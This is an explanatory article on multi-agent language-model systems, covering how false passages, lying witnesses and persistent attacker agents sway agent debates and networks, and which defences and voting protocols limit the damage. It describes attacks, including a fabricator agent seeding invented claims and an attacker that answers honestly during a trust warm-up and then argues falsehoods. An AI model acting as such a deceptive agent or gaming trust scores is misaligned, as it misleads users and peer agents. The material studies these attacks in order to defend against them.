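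The researchers also built a monitor that warns agents when a feed strongly promotes a claim but no single post directly supports it. They tested it with four models on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and let the agents answer "uncertain". Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. It was highest, at 68.3 to 76.8 per cent, when fictional names replaced the real ones. But the scoring counted "uncertain" as correct for every rumour, so an agent that never accepted a claim would have scored 66.4 per cent. The monitor made agents more cautious, but their best scores were only 2 to 10 points above that baseline.

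## Does discussion correct misinformation or spread it?

Agents that answer in isolation can neither mislead nor correct one another. If one of the seven agents judging the helmet recall has read a false page, discussion could correct that agent, or it could mislead three others and give the wrong answer a majority of four. Even when no agent is misinformed, agents that adopt one another's answers lose the independence that voting relies on.

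### Experiments with people

Experiments on human groups support both expectations. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. Each student estimated every answer five times and earned money for each estimate close to the truth. Between estimates, students saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's estimates on another two, and nothing about the others' estimates on the remaining two.

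When students could see what others had answered, their estimates converged, but the error of the group's combined estimate barely changed. Since the group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates, the students must have become more accurate on average. They also became more confident, and their estimates shifted so that the truth lay closer to the edge of the range, which made the group a worse guide for an outsider.

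The feedback was sometimes poor because a few enormous guesses inflated the averages that students saw. Across all groups, the first estimates for the murder question averaged 838, while the true figure was 198. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) questions the general lesson and cites earlier work in which feedback, given as statistics or arguments, made estimates more accurate.

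Joshua Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that influence can help. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group, and asked for estimates of quantities such as the calories in food. Group estimates improved in the decentralised networks and got worse in the centralised ones, according to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*

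Discussion can correct an error or spread it, as a small example shows. Suppose three agents estimate 100, 140 and 180 when the true value is 100, so their average is 140. If each moves halfway towards the average, the estimates become 120, 140 and 160, and the average is still 140. If the accurate agent stays at 100 and the third still moves to 160, the average improves to about 133. If the first two agents instead move halfway towards the third agent's estimate of 180, the average worsens to 160.

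So influence helps if the more accurate members move less, and hurts if too many members listen to an inaccurate one. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, a reanalysis of four datasets, likewise attributes the conflicting results to the combination of network centralisation and people's initial estimates.

### Why debate might change nothing on average

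Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that voting accounts for most of the apparent gains from AI debates. They gave seven sets of questions to groups of five copies of a small language model. The table shows averages over the seven sets for a vote on the agents' first answers and for votes after debates in which every agent read all the others' answers.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
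|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The whole gap in accuracy between the Qwen vote and the two-round debate came from arithmetic problems, where the vote was right 99 per cent of the time and the debate 76 per cent. On the other six sets, both averaged about 73 per cent. Debate therefore did not always reduce accuracy, but it rarely helped enough to justify the extra computation.

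Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model. Each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to that weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself. Suppose five agents start with a weight of 2 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one, so each is right two times in three. On average, 3⅓ of the five answers are right, so the weight on the right answer rises to 5⅓ out of 8, which is still two-thirds.

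The same happens with any starting weights. If an agent's total weight is *A* and it reads *n* answers, each right with probability *p*, its expected belief in the right answer after the round is

(Ap + np) / (A + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A single debate may move an agent towards the truth or away from it, but over many debates the movements cancel out.

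Discussion can still make the group's vote less accurate in this model. A majority of the five agents is right 79.0 per cent of the time before discussion and 75.7 per cent after one round. The vote worsens even though each agent is as accurate as before, because all five have updated on the same answers. If only one of the first five answers was right, every agent's chance of being right drops to 37.5 per cent.

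The theorem assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons behind them. Debate would raise expected correctness only if right answers spread more easily than wrong ones, agents that are right keep their answers longer than agents that are wrong, or agents bring different information.

### Three agents and a false passage

A debate can appear to correct an error that voting alone would have corrected. Suppose agents are right 80 per cent of the time normally and 20 per cent of the time after reading a false passage. If one of three agents has read it, a majority vote without discussion is right 70.4 per cent of the time, because the other two can outvote the misinformed agent. Comparing a debate that is right 70 per cent of the time with a lone misinformed agent would credit discussion with a 50-point gain that voting alone could produce.

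Jonas Becker and colleagues avoided this with an exposure-matched baseline. For every debate in which *k* of three agents had read a false passage, they also took a majority vote over three independent answers from the same model, *k* of them produced after reading the passage. Any difference between the debate's result and the vote's comes from the debate.

The MINT dataset, built for the study, has 1,142 questions. They include common-sense questions and moral judgements, each with two options, and open-ended factual questions that take several steps to answer. For each question, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B wrote a false statement supporting a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumour, satire and propaganda. Style made little difference to single agents. The debates used only the plain false statements, on 395 questions where two other models had confirmed that the statement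 was misleading.

Each group had three agents running the same model, which was Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. When no agent was misinformed, debate and voting did not differ significantly in 16 of 18 comparisons. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the matched vote. On moral judgements, debate was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models, because the misinformed agent persuaded peers that would otherwise have outvoted it.

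With two or three misinformed agents, debate scored up to 24 points higher than the matched vote. GLM and gpt-oss gained on all three kinds of question. Llama gained on moral judgements, and on factual questions when all three agents were misinformed, but its debates scored 7 points below the vote on common-sense questions. A designer who expects most agents to be misinformed therefore has some reason to let them debate. But these debates were still far less accurate than a single agent that had read nothing.

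The misinformed agent disagreed with a given peer 50 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with 7 to 39 per cent for an uninformed agent, so it had many more chances to change someone's mind. But an uninformed agent that disagreed with it was no more likely to adopt its answer than to adopt the answer of another dissenting peer.

The misinformed agent's place in the speaking order also mattered. Its answer was adopted in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17 per cent when it spoke first. This is especially risky when the last speaker's answer becomes the group's decision. With one misinformed agent, voting at the end of the debate scored 6 to 13 points higher than using the last speaker's answer, on moral judgements for every model and on common-sense questions for gpt-oss. When all three agents had read the same false passage, the last speaker did about as well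 as the vote or better, by up to 9 points, possibly because it had heard the whole debate.

Becker and colleagues also ran common-sense debates with five agents. Accuracy was 75 to 87 per cent when no agent was misinformed and fell to 37 to 58 per cent when all five were. Only 10 to 36 per cent of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. When the group answered correctly, the informed agents had mostly outvoted the misinformed ones without convincing them.

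### A warning that worked and a verifier that failed

Adding a sentence that told agents the extra information might be unreliable recovered some of the lost accuracy. When all three agents had read the false passage, accuracy rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points when the agents voted and up to 28 when the last speaker decided. When only one agent had read it, the warning helped only where the other two weren't already outvoting that agent. The warning didn't significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true or when there was no passage, so it is a low-risk precaution for designers who can't tell in advance which sources are false.

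The researchers also added a verifier, an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed between 2 and 25 per cent of final answers but never raised accuracy, and for two models it lowered accuracy on moral judgements by 7 or 8 points. The verifier spoke after the agents had already stated their solutions. It also had no outside evidence, so it couldn't establish whether an unsupported claim was false.

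The results may not carry over to other groups. Every group consisted of copies of a single model, and a group of different models might include one that recognises the falsehood. Becker and colleagues also kept the speaking order fixed within each debate. A language model wrote the false passages. On the two tasks with two answer options, the passages used in the debates lowered a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as those that failed the check.

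### When no agent has all the evidence

Agents in these debates could each have answered alone, but there is more reason for agents to discuss a question when the evidence is scattered among them. In the August 2026 experiment *When Truth Is Distributed*, five agents had to work out where an object ended up after several moves, and none had seen every move. In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle and back to the pantry. One agent, Hannah, saw the last two moves, another saw only the first, and a third saw only the last.

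Before the agents communicated, no group had a majority for the right location, and more than 75 per cent of individual answers were "unknown". After honest agents read one another's reports, about 62 per cent of groups had a majority for the right location, and three rounds of discussion raised this to 72.5 per cent. This is the clearest benefit of communication in any of these experiments.

The benefit depended on the witnesses being honest. When one key witness lied, only 14.2 per cent of groups reached a truthful majority. The experiment used 120 stories with each of three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, and all three did significantly worse with a liar present. Grok was the best at combining honest evidence but did worst when one member lied. In groups with a liar, three rounds of discussion raised the share with a truthful majority by only 2 percentage points, while the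 share with a majority for the false location rose by 16.

The other agents were much more likely to endorse the liar's account than that of an honest witness who had seen the same final move (70.7 against 25.4 per cent). This may be partly because, in a third of the stories, the liar invented one more move after the real last one. An agent that saw the turnip go back into the pantry can't rule out that someone moved it again later, so believing the new report isn't foolish unless there is some reason to doubt the witness. The lies did the most damage in these stories. The results may therefore reflect how readily agents trust a false eyewitness more than how badly they reason.

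In a test with GPT-5.5, the key witness's lie also misled the other agents when the witness left before the discussion began. When the witness left without giving evidence, the other four agents reached a truthful majority in 93 of the 120 stories. When it gave its false testimony before leaving, they did so in only 37, and honest agents kept repeating the lie during the discussion.

Adding three agents with no evidence of their own to the discussion made the groups more cautious. Majorities for the false location fell by 90 per cent, but majorities for the true location fell too, and more groups ended undecided. That is an improvement only where a wrong decision is worse than no decision.

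### Repeated contact with an invented claim

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can also remember what they have read and publish it for others to find. They wrote 540 false claims about invented things, such as products that don't exist. Each network had five honest agents and one fabricator that promoted one of these claims, and all six could search a shared simulated web. In each of ten rounds, the agents searched, read their neighbours' messages, stated whether they accepted the claim and updated their memories. Honest agents that accepted the claim published an article supporting it, which the others could find in the next round.

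Models tested alone accepted at most 9.1 per cent of the false claims. After ten rounds in the network, honest agents accepted between 33.7 and 96.0 per cent, depending on the model and the communication pattern. Averaged over three patterns, Claude Sonnet 5 was the most resistant, accepting 35.1 per cent, while GPT-5.5 accepted 50.4 per cent and Qwen3-32B 94.5 per cent. Larger models weren't reliably safer, since the smaller Qwen3-8B accepted 85.0 per cent, less than Qwen3-32B.

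Conversation alone may not have caused this. From the first round, every honest agent could find the fabricator's articles on the shared web, much like seven agents reading the same false page. The model on its own had seen no articles, so comparing the two conditions doesn't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the articles. Acceptance also stayed high when honest agents published nothing.

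In a test with two small models, stopping the fabricator after the fifth round barely helped. By the tenth round, average acceptance had changed by less than a percentage point at each level of plausibility. The fabricator's articles were still on the web, and its claims were still in the agents' memories.

A general reminder to think independently and judge the evidence lowered acceptance only from 84.4 to 79.7 per cent. The warning in Becker and colleagues' debates did much more in some cases, probably because those agents often knew the right answer without the passage. Agents could not already know the truth about a newly invented product. Corrections of the specific claim worked better than the general reminder. Publishing refutations on the simulated web lowered acceptance to 57.1 per cent, and sending a correction to every honest agent lowered it to 27.8 per cent.

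### Can agents keep the good revisions and block the bad ones?

Yibo Hu (2026) argues in *One Axis, No Brake* that letting agents change wrong answers while stopping them from abandoning right ones is as hard as knowing which answers were right. A revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was correct, so a filter that could identify harmful revisions would also identify correct original answers.

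Hu tested how well signals from a model show whether its first answer was right when its peers disagree. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, learned that a panel of peers disagreed, and answered again. The signals were the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it gave to its answers and its internal activity. Hu scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a right answer above a wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the model and the questions. A filter that caught about 95 per cent of harmful revisions also blocked most of the helpful ones.

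Hu also altered the models' internal activity to make them trust themselves more or less. Moderate changes affected harmful and helpful revisions almost equally, with a gap of less than 5 percentage points in the two models that gave precise results. Stronger changes separated them in one small model, Qwen2.5-3B. At the strongest setting, harmful revisions fell to 35 per cent of their original rate and helpful ones to 69 per cent. Hu doesn't consider this a usable filter because it prevents many helpful revisions, but a group whose members usually start out right might still benefit from it.

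The argument shows that a filter without new information can't be perfect, but an imperfect filter may still be useful. In Hu's experiment, the models also saw none of their peers' reasons. They learned only how many peers had disagreed and sometimes how confident those peers were, so the experiment tested social pressure more than debate.

Groups that revised their answers repeatedly usually ended up right only if they began mostly right. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right ended up right 71 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with at most 32 per cent for groups that began mostly wrong. Increasing the group size from 6 to 24 agents didn't help.

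### Testing the conditions for a useful debate

Right answers sometimes spread more easily than wrong ones. On Becker and colleagues' common-sense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48 to 81 per cent of the gain from giving it to all three. Giving one agent a false passage produced only 25 to 28 per cent of the loss from giving it to all three. On factual questions the advantage was smaller, and with GLM it disappeared. In the turnip stories, the false account spread more easily. The difference may arise because agents can check a common-sense claim against what they already know, but cannot check another agent's report of something only that agent saw.

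There is less evidence that agents hold out longer when they are right. In Hu's experiment, Qwen2.5-3B gave up 96 per cent of its right answers and 98 per cent of its wrong ones when faced with unanimous or near-unanimous disagreement, whereas people who know the answer might refuse to change it. An agent that yields so readily provides none of the resistance that improved the average in the example with three estimates.

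The evidence is strongest that discussion helps when agents share different information. In the turnip stories, truthful majorities among honest agents rose from zero to 72.5 per cent. Copies of one model that have all read the same question have little to share, which is consistent with the small effect of debate when Becker and colleagues gave no agent misinformation.

Hu found that groups that start mostly wrong usually stay wrong, while Becker and colleagues found that debate helped most when the majority was misinformed. The source of the error probably explains much of this difference. Hu's groups were wrong because the models had the facts wrong. Becker and colleagues' agents were often wrong only because they had read a passage that contradicted something the model would otherwise have got right, and reading their peers' reasoning gave them a chance to recover it. A debate about the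 helmet might therefore correct agents that knew there was no recall before they read a false page, but there would be no knowledge to recover if their models had never learned anything about the helmet.

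## Can one persistent agent take over a network?

An agent that never changes its mind can gain influence over several rounds of discussion simply because the other agents keep changing theirs. This follows from a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, in which each agent repeatedly replaces its belief with a weighted average of the beliefs it hears, usually including its own.

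Suppose each of the seven agents judging the helmet gives a probability that there was a recall. Six agents start at 0, and one that has read a false page starts at 1. In each round, every agent moves halfway toward the average of the other six. All seven converge on the average of their starting beliefs, which is 1/7, or about 0.14. If some agents had more listeners or were trusted more than others, their starting beliefs would count for more.

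Now suppose the seventh agent is an attacker that stays at 1 whatever it hears. In the first round, each honest agent moves from 0 to 1/12. Each later round closes a twelfth of the remaining gap between the honest agents and the attacker. The honest agents pass 0.5 after eight rounds, reach 0.93 after thirty and keep moving towards 1.

An attacker that never changes its belief takes over any connected group whose other members are all willing to change theirs. Once beliefs have stopped changing, each honest agent's belief equals the average of what it hears. The honest agent furthest from the attacker's belief can match that average only if all the agents it listens to are equally far away, because none is further. The same is true of the agents they listen to, and so on until the chain reaches the attacker, whose distance is zero. Every honest agent must therefore have ended up at the attacker's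 belief. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attacker doesn't need to be competent or especially trusted, since trust only affects how quickly it wins.

A second immovable agent prevents a complete takeover. If one of the six honest agents stays at 0, the other five settle at 0.5.

### Attachment to a first opinion

In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model in which agents also feel a permanent pull towards their initial belief. Abedini and colleagues use this version of it:

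bᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢ sᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) αᵢ bᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t).

Here bᵢ(t) is agent *i*'s belief in round *t*, and sᵢ is its initial belief. Its stubbornness, γᵢ, is the weight it gives to that initial belief in every round. Its resistance to peers, αᵢ, determines how much of the remaining weight goes to its current belief. The rest is divided among its peers' beliefs, where wᵢⱼ is peer *j*'s share and the shares add up to 1. If γᵢ is zero for every agent, the equation reduces to DeGroot's repeated averaging.

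With γ = 1/3 and α = 1/2, an agent's new belief is the average of its initial belief, its current belief and its peers' average belief, all weighted equally. If it starts at 0.1 and its peers stay at 0.7, it moves to 0.3, then to about 0.37, and settles at 0.4. That is halfway between its initial belief and its peers' average, because those two have equal weight and the agent's current belief has no further effect once it stops changing.

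The weight that peers have in this final position is the agent's peer influence:

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α).

In the example it is 0.5. Raising either γ or α lowers it.

### Where the attacker sits

In a star network, one central agent (the hub) exchanges messages with all the others (the leaves), and the leaves hear only from the hub. In a fully connected network, every agent hears from every other agent. Abedini and colleagues calculated how much of the group's average final belief comes from an attacker that never changes its own belief in each kind of network.

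In one example, six agents have a peer influence of 0.5, and each divides its attention equally among the agents it hears. The attacker's belief is set to 1 and the five honest agents' initial beliefs to 0, so the group's average final belief equals the attacker's share.

If the attacker is the hub, each leaf hears only the attacker and settles halfway, at 0.5. The average across all six agents, including the attacker, is (1 + 5 × 0.5)/6, or about 0.58.

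In the fully connected network, each honest agent gives the attacker 0.2 of its attention and the other four honest agents a combined 0.8. If the honest agents settle at *x*, then *x* = 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8*x*), so *x* = 1/6. The average across all six agents, including the attacker at 1, is 0.31.

If the attacker is a leaf, it can reach the other leaves only through an honest hub. The hub settles at 0.125 and passes on half of that, so the other four leaves settle at 0.0625. The average is 0.23.

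These shares understate the differences because they include the attacker's own belief. The average belief of the five honest agents alone is 0.5 with the attacker at the hub, 0.17 in the fully connected network and 0.075 with the attacker at a leaf.

Adding honest agents dilutes the attacker only if they also take attention away from it:

| Attacker's share of the average final belief | 6 agents | 21 agents, equal attention | 21 agents, attacker keeps 0.2 | Very large group, equal attention | Very large group, attacker keeps 0.2 |
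|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 58% | 52% | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| Fully connected | 31% | 9% | 21% | 0% | 17% |
| Leaf of a star | 23% | 6% | 11% | 0% | 6% |

As a network grows, an attacker might keep a constant share of the other agents' attention by arguing more forcefully than anyone else. An attacker at the hub doesn't have to compete for attention, so adding agents barely helps the network resist it.

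Peer influence matters at least as much as position. When peer influence is 0.5, an attacker in the fully connected group of six would need two-thirds of every honest agent's attention to determine more than half of the outcome. At 0.8, an equal share of one-fifth is enough.

### Tests with language models

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions with six language models, in groups of four, six or eight agents that included one attacker. They used 100 questions from a common-sense test and 100 that asked which software tool suited a request. Every agent first answered alone, then revised its answer over ten rounds, each time stating a probability for each of five options. The researchers gave the attacker a random wrong answer and told it to defend that answer as its own view.

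In one case, a user wanted to send an urgent text message, and all five honest agents at first chose the right tool, SMS_v2. The attacker, a leaf, argued for a tool called petFood, claiming that the obvious name was a trap. The hub switched to petFood after one round and the other leaves after two, and the group stayed with it until the end. Equal attention to every leaf can't explain the hub's switch, because four of the five leaves still backed the right tool at that point.

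The researchers measured how often honest agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one. They counted only questions that every honest agent ended up answering correctly when there was no attacker. The table shows results for groups of six, averaged over both question sets and four settings for the honest agents' personalities:

| Model | Attacker at the hub | Fully connected | Attacker at a leaf |
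|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 9% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 58% | 9% | 8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 20% | 17% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 33% | 24% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 66% | 43% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82% | 67% | 59% |
| Average | 65% | 33% | 24% |

The order matches the theory for every model, but the choice of model matters as much as the network. Gemini 3 Flash gave in more often to an attacker at a leaf than MiniMax-M2.5 did to one at the hub. Larger groups generally resisted better, though size helped less when the attacker was at the hub.

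The equations also fitted the agents' stated beliefs closely. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for one no better than a constant average, ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 across models and question sets. When the researchers fitted the equations to data through round seven and predicted the last three rounds, R² ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. This prediction test is fairly easy because beliefs usually settle within ten rounds, so a forecast of no further change might also score well.

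The agents' instructions may partly explain why their behaviour fit the equations. Abedini and colleagues told highly agreeable agents to shift 70 to 80 per cent when a peer gave any reasoning, and moderately agreeable ones to shift 30 to 40 per cent when a peer exposed a real gap. Agents that follow such instructions will behave somewhat as the equations describe, regardless of how they would behave otherwise.

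Other studies found a poorer match with the classical models. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that groups usually reached a consensus, but that it depended on the topic and the language model's biases, and barely on the agents' starting opinions. DeGroot's model can't produce this result, but the Friedkin–Johnsen model can if agents are permanently pulled towards what the language model learned in training rather than the position the experimenter assigned. In that case, copies of one language model would drift back to the same view from any starting point, even if that view was false and no attacker was present.

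*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) contradicts Abedini and colleagues in its title, and its subtitle describes a breakdown of classical consensus among language models. It infers an agent's belief from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, whereas Abedini and colleagues asked agents to write their beliefs down.

### Do more connections make a group safer?

An earlier experiment, *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), seemed to support the researchers' conclusion that less connected networks are safer. They placed one attacker among six copies of GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, and let them exchange answers for ten turns. On 153 factual statements, the accuracy of the five honest agents fell from 95.0 to 66.8 per cent in a star, from 94.1 to 80.4 per cent in a fully connected network, and from 93.5 to 84.2 per cent in a chain, where each agent communicates only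 with its neighbours.

Their results don't fit that conclusion very well. The fully connected network has the most connections, yet it came second of five on the factual statements and first on mathematics problems. A tree has as few connections as a chain, but it came fourth on the factual statements.

The attacker's position explains the results better. The centrality figures that Yu and colleagues published imply that the attacker was at the end of the chain, at the root of the tree and at the hub of the star. They also imply that the star's outer agents were linked to their neighbours in a ring. Applying the Friedkin–Johnsen equation to these networks, with a peer influence of 0.5 and equal attention, gives nearly the same order as the experiment:

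| Network | Average final belief of honest agents (0 = own view, 1 = attacker's) | Accuracy lost on factual statements |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, attacker at one end | 0.07 | 9 points |
| Ring | 0.15 | 16 points |
| Tree, attacker at the root | 0.17 | 19 points |
| Fully connected | 0.17 | 14 points |
| Star with linked outer agents, attacker at the hub | 0.25 | 28 points |

The predicted and measured losses of accuracy are close in size partly by luck, because the peer influence of 0.5 was chosen arbitrarily. The networks follow the predicted order except for the fully connected one, which lost less accuracy than the equation suggests.

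A new connection can help or hurt the attacker, depending on which agents it joins. Moving from the chain to the fully connected network raises the attacker's audience from one agent to five, and the honest agents' average belief rises from 0.07 to 0.17. In an ordinary star with the attacker at the hub, all five honest agents already hear the attacker, so new connections only let them hear one another. Linking the honest agents in a ring lowers their average belief from 0.5 to 0.25, and connecting them all to one another lowers it to 0.17. More connections can therefore make a group less safe, even though an attacker does the most damage at the hub of a sparse network. Some protocols that filter out suspicious messages also need many connections to work.

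The same reasoning explains why adding honest agents did little to protect the star network in the *NetSafe* experiments, where accuracy on the factual statements fell from 74.9 to 71.1 per cent as the number of honest agents rose from seven to nine. If the outer agents form a ring, each one hears from the attacker and two neighbours however large the ring is, so the attacker's share of what it hears stays at a third.

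When a designer can't tell which agent will be malicious, a star network is not clearly worse than a fully connected one. If each of the six agents is equally likely to be the attacker, the attacker will be the hub one time in six. At the average success rates Abedini and colleagues measured, attacks would then succeed 31 per cent of the time in the star and 33 per cent in the fully connected network. But the star's risk depends heavily on the hub, so the hub is worth protecting, and a star is a bad arrangement where an attacker can choose its own position.

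### Adjusting trust during the discussion

Abedini and colleagues also tried to make honest agents listen less to the attacker. They gave each agent a trust weight between 0 and 1, based on how often its answers were right before discussion began. They displayed the weight next to the agent's messages and told the other agents to follow their most trusted peers, even against a majority.

In the warm-up version, the agents first answered ten questions with known answers. Each agent's trust weight was then fixed at its accuracy squared, so an agent that got eight right received 0.64. In another version, all agents started at 0.5, and the weights changed only after a random fifth of the real questions. A hybrid set the weights in the warm-up and then kept updating them.

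An attacker that knows when the warm-up takes place can answer honestly until it ends. The table shows how often honest agents gave up right answers, averaged over the three network positions:

| | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | gpt-oss-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Random updates | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
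| Warm-up, attacker games it | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Hybrid, attacker games the warm-up | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

The warm-up worked well against a naive attacker, but it made every group much more vulnerable to one that used the warm-up to gain trust. Suppose the attacker gets all ten warm-up questions right and each honest agent gets eight. If agents paid attention in proportion to trust, the attacker's share of attention in a fully connected group of six would rise only from 20 to 28 per cent. That is too small an increase to explain a jump from 9 to 95 per cent, so the instruction to follow the most trusted agents probably caused most of the jump.

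The hybrid, which Abedini and colleagues present as an effective countermeasure, repaired most of the harm, but three of the five models still did worse with it than with no defence. The researchers note that an attacker who knows the warm-up schedule is a worst case. But trust depends only on answers given before discussion, so an attacker could also answer correctly at first, argue for a falsehood later and keep its high trust score. Peers might notice the switch, but the trust weights would not reflect it.

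The defence also needs an owner who knows some of the right answers and can set everyone's weights. A decentralised network has no such owner, so its agents would have to build reputations from their dealings with one another.

### Stubborn agents also resist correction

The equations are the same whether the persistent agent is right or wrong. Suppose five agents in a fully connected group of six believe that the helmet was recalled, and the sixth has read the manufacturer's accurate statement and never changes its mind. With a peer influence of 0.5, the five move only a sixth of the way towards the truth, as far as a persistent liar would have moved them towards a falsehood. Lowering peer influence to 0.2 limits either agent to moving the others 5 per cent of the way, while raising it to 0.9 lets either move them 64 per cent.

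Stubbornness therefore helps most when agents usually start out right, and hurts most when one member has evidence that the others lack. In the stories about the moved turnip, honest groups could work out the answer only because agents accepted reports of moves they hadn't seen. The success rates of Abedini and colleagues' attacks don't measure this harm, because they count right answers that agents abandoned but leave out wrong answers that they corrected.

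Highly agreeable agents can be safer than moderately agreeable ones if they hear enough honest peers. When the attacker was at the hub, highly agreeable copies of gpt-oss-120B gave up right answers to common-sense questions 99 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for moderately agreeable ones. In the fully connected network, the highly agreeable copies did so 5 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the moderately agreeable ones. (The published table calls this setting stubbornness, but the prompts and the results at the hub fit agreeableness.) Each agent there heard five peers, four of them honest, so following the group probably protected it. With Gemini 3 Flash, highly agreeable agents did worse in both networks.

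Making honest agents more persuasive lowered the attacker's success more consistently than other changes to their personalities. This takes attention away from the attacker without making any agent refuse to listen, but a persuasive honest agent that is wrong will also mislead its peers more.

Ideally, agents would hold firm only on questions they understand, and to some extent they already do. When Yu and colleagues had one attacker defend social stereotypes, honest agents still recognised the statements as biased at least 99.6 per cent of the time, probably because their training had given them firm views on the subject. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) likewise finds that stubbornness and influence change with the question. According to its summary, discussion can beat both a single agent and a fixed ensemble when the agents with the most influence on a question are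 also the most competent to answer it. However, a group can't observe competence directly, so it may be unable to tell a confident attacker from an agent that knows the answer.

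## Which protocols limit the damage done by lying agents?

A group can limit the damage a liar does even when it can't tell the liar from a well-informed member. To do this, it needs a protocol, a fixed set of rules for which messages agents send and how they combine the ones they receive.

Without a protocol, liars can make honest agents reach different results in even a simple vote by telling them different things. Suppose five of the seven agents judging the helmet are honest and split 3–2 for "not recalled". The two liars send "not recalled" votes to the three honest agents who voted that way and "recalled" votes to the other two. The three then count 5–2 for "not recalled", while the other two count 4–3 for "recalled".

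Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, worked out when honest members can prevent this. They imagined generals camped around an enemy city who communicate by messenger and must all attack or all retreat, although some of them are traitors. If every loyal general applies the same voting rule to the same list of votes, they all reach the same decision. The hard part is giving everyone the same list. For each general's vote, a protocol must meet two conditions:

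- All loyal recipients settle on the same value for that vote.
- If the sender is loyal, that value is the one it sent.

### Why seven agents can withstand two liars

Three agents can't meet both conditions if one of them lies. Call them A, B and C, and suppose A sends its vote to the other two, who then compare what they heard. In one case A is honest and votes "recalled", but C falsely tells B that A said "not recalled". B must settle on "recalled", because A is honest. In another case A lies, telling B "recalled" and C "not recalled", and C truthfully tells B what it heard. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it again settles on "recalled". By the same reasoning C must settle on "not recalled", and the two honest agents disagree.

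Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that three processors cannot tolerate one faulty processor, although engineers had generally assumed they could.

Because three agents cannot withstand one liar, six cannot withstand two. If a protocol let six agents withstand two liars, three agents could run it by each playing two of the six parts. One liar among the three would make only two parts dishonest, so the protocol would still work and three agents would have withstood one liar, which is impossible. In general, withstanding *f* liars takes at least 3*f* + 1 agents, which means four agents for one liar, seven for two and ten for three.

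Four agents can withstand one liar by adding a second round of messages. The sender gives its vote to the other three, each of them tells the other two what it received, and each takes the majority of the three values it now has. If the sender is honest, at most one of those values is false, so the majority is correct. If the sender is the liar, the other three are honest and end up with the same three values, so they reach the same result whatever the sender told them.

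With seven agents and two liars, the protocol needs a third round, in which agents pass on what others claimed to have heard. Spreading one agent's vote takes 156 messages (6 + 30 + 120), and spreading all seven takes 1,092. Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives intact, and that recipients know who sent it and notice when one is missing. An attacker with several false identities counts as several liars.

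The limit also applies to agents that only need to agree approximately. Even if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, more than two-thirds of them must be loyal.

Digital signatures relax this requirement. If nobody can forge or alter a signed vote, C can't invent one for A. If A signs two different votes, B and C can compare them and see that A lied. Pease and colleagues found that 2*f* + 1 agents are then enough, so seven could withstand three liars. Signatures can even keep one agent's message consistent across all the honest agents, however many liars there are, but liars still win a majority vote if they outnumber the honest agents.

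### Agreement on a false answer

The theorem guarantees that the honest agents agree, but not that their answer is true. In the example with the 3–2 split, the protocol gives all five honest agents the same seven votes. If both liars vote "recalled", every honest agent counts 4–3 for "recalled", so they all agree on a false answer even though the protocol has worked as intended. When each honest agent is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote of seven agents that includes two such liars is right only 52.8 per cent of the time, and exchanging messages about who voted for what cannot raise that figure.

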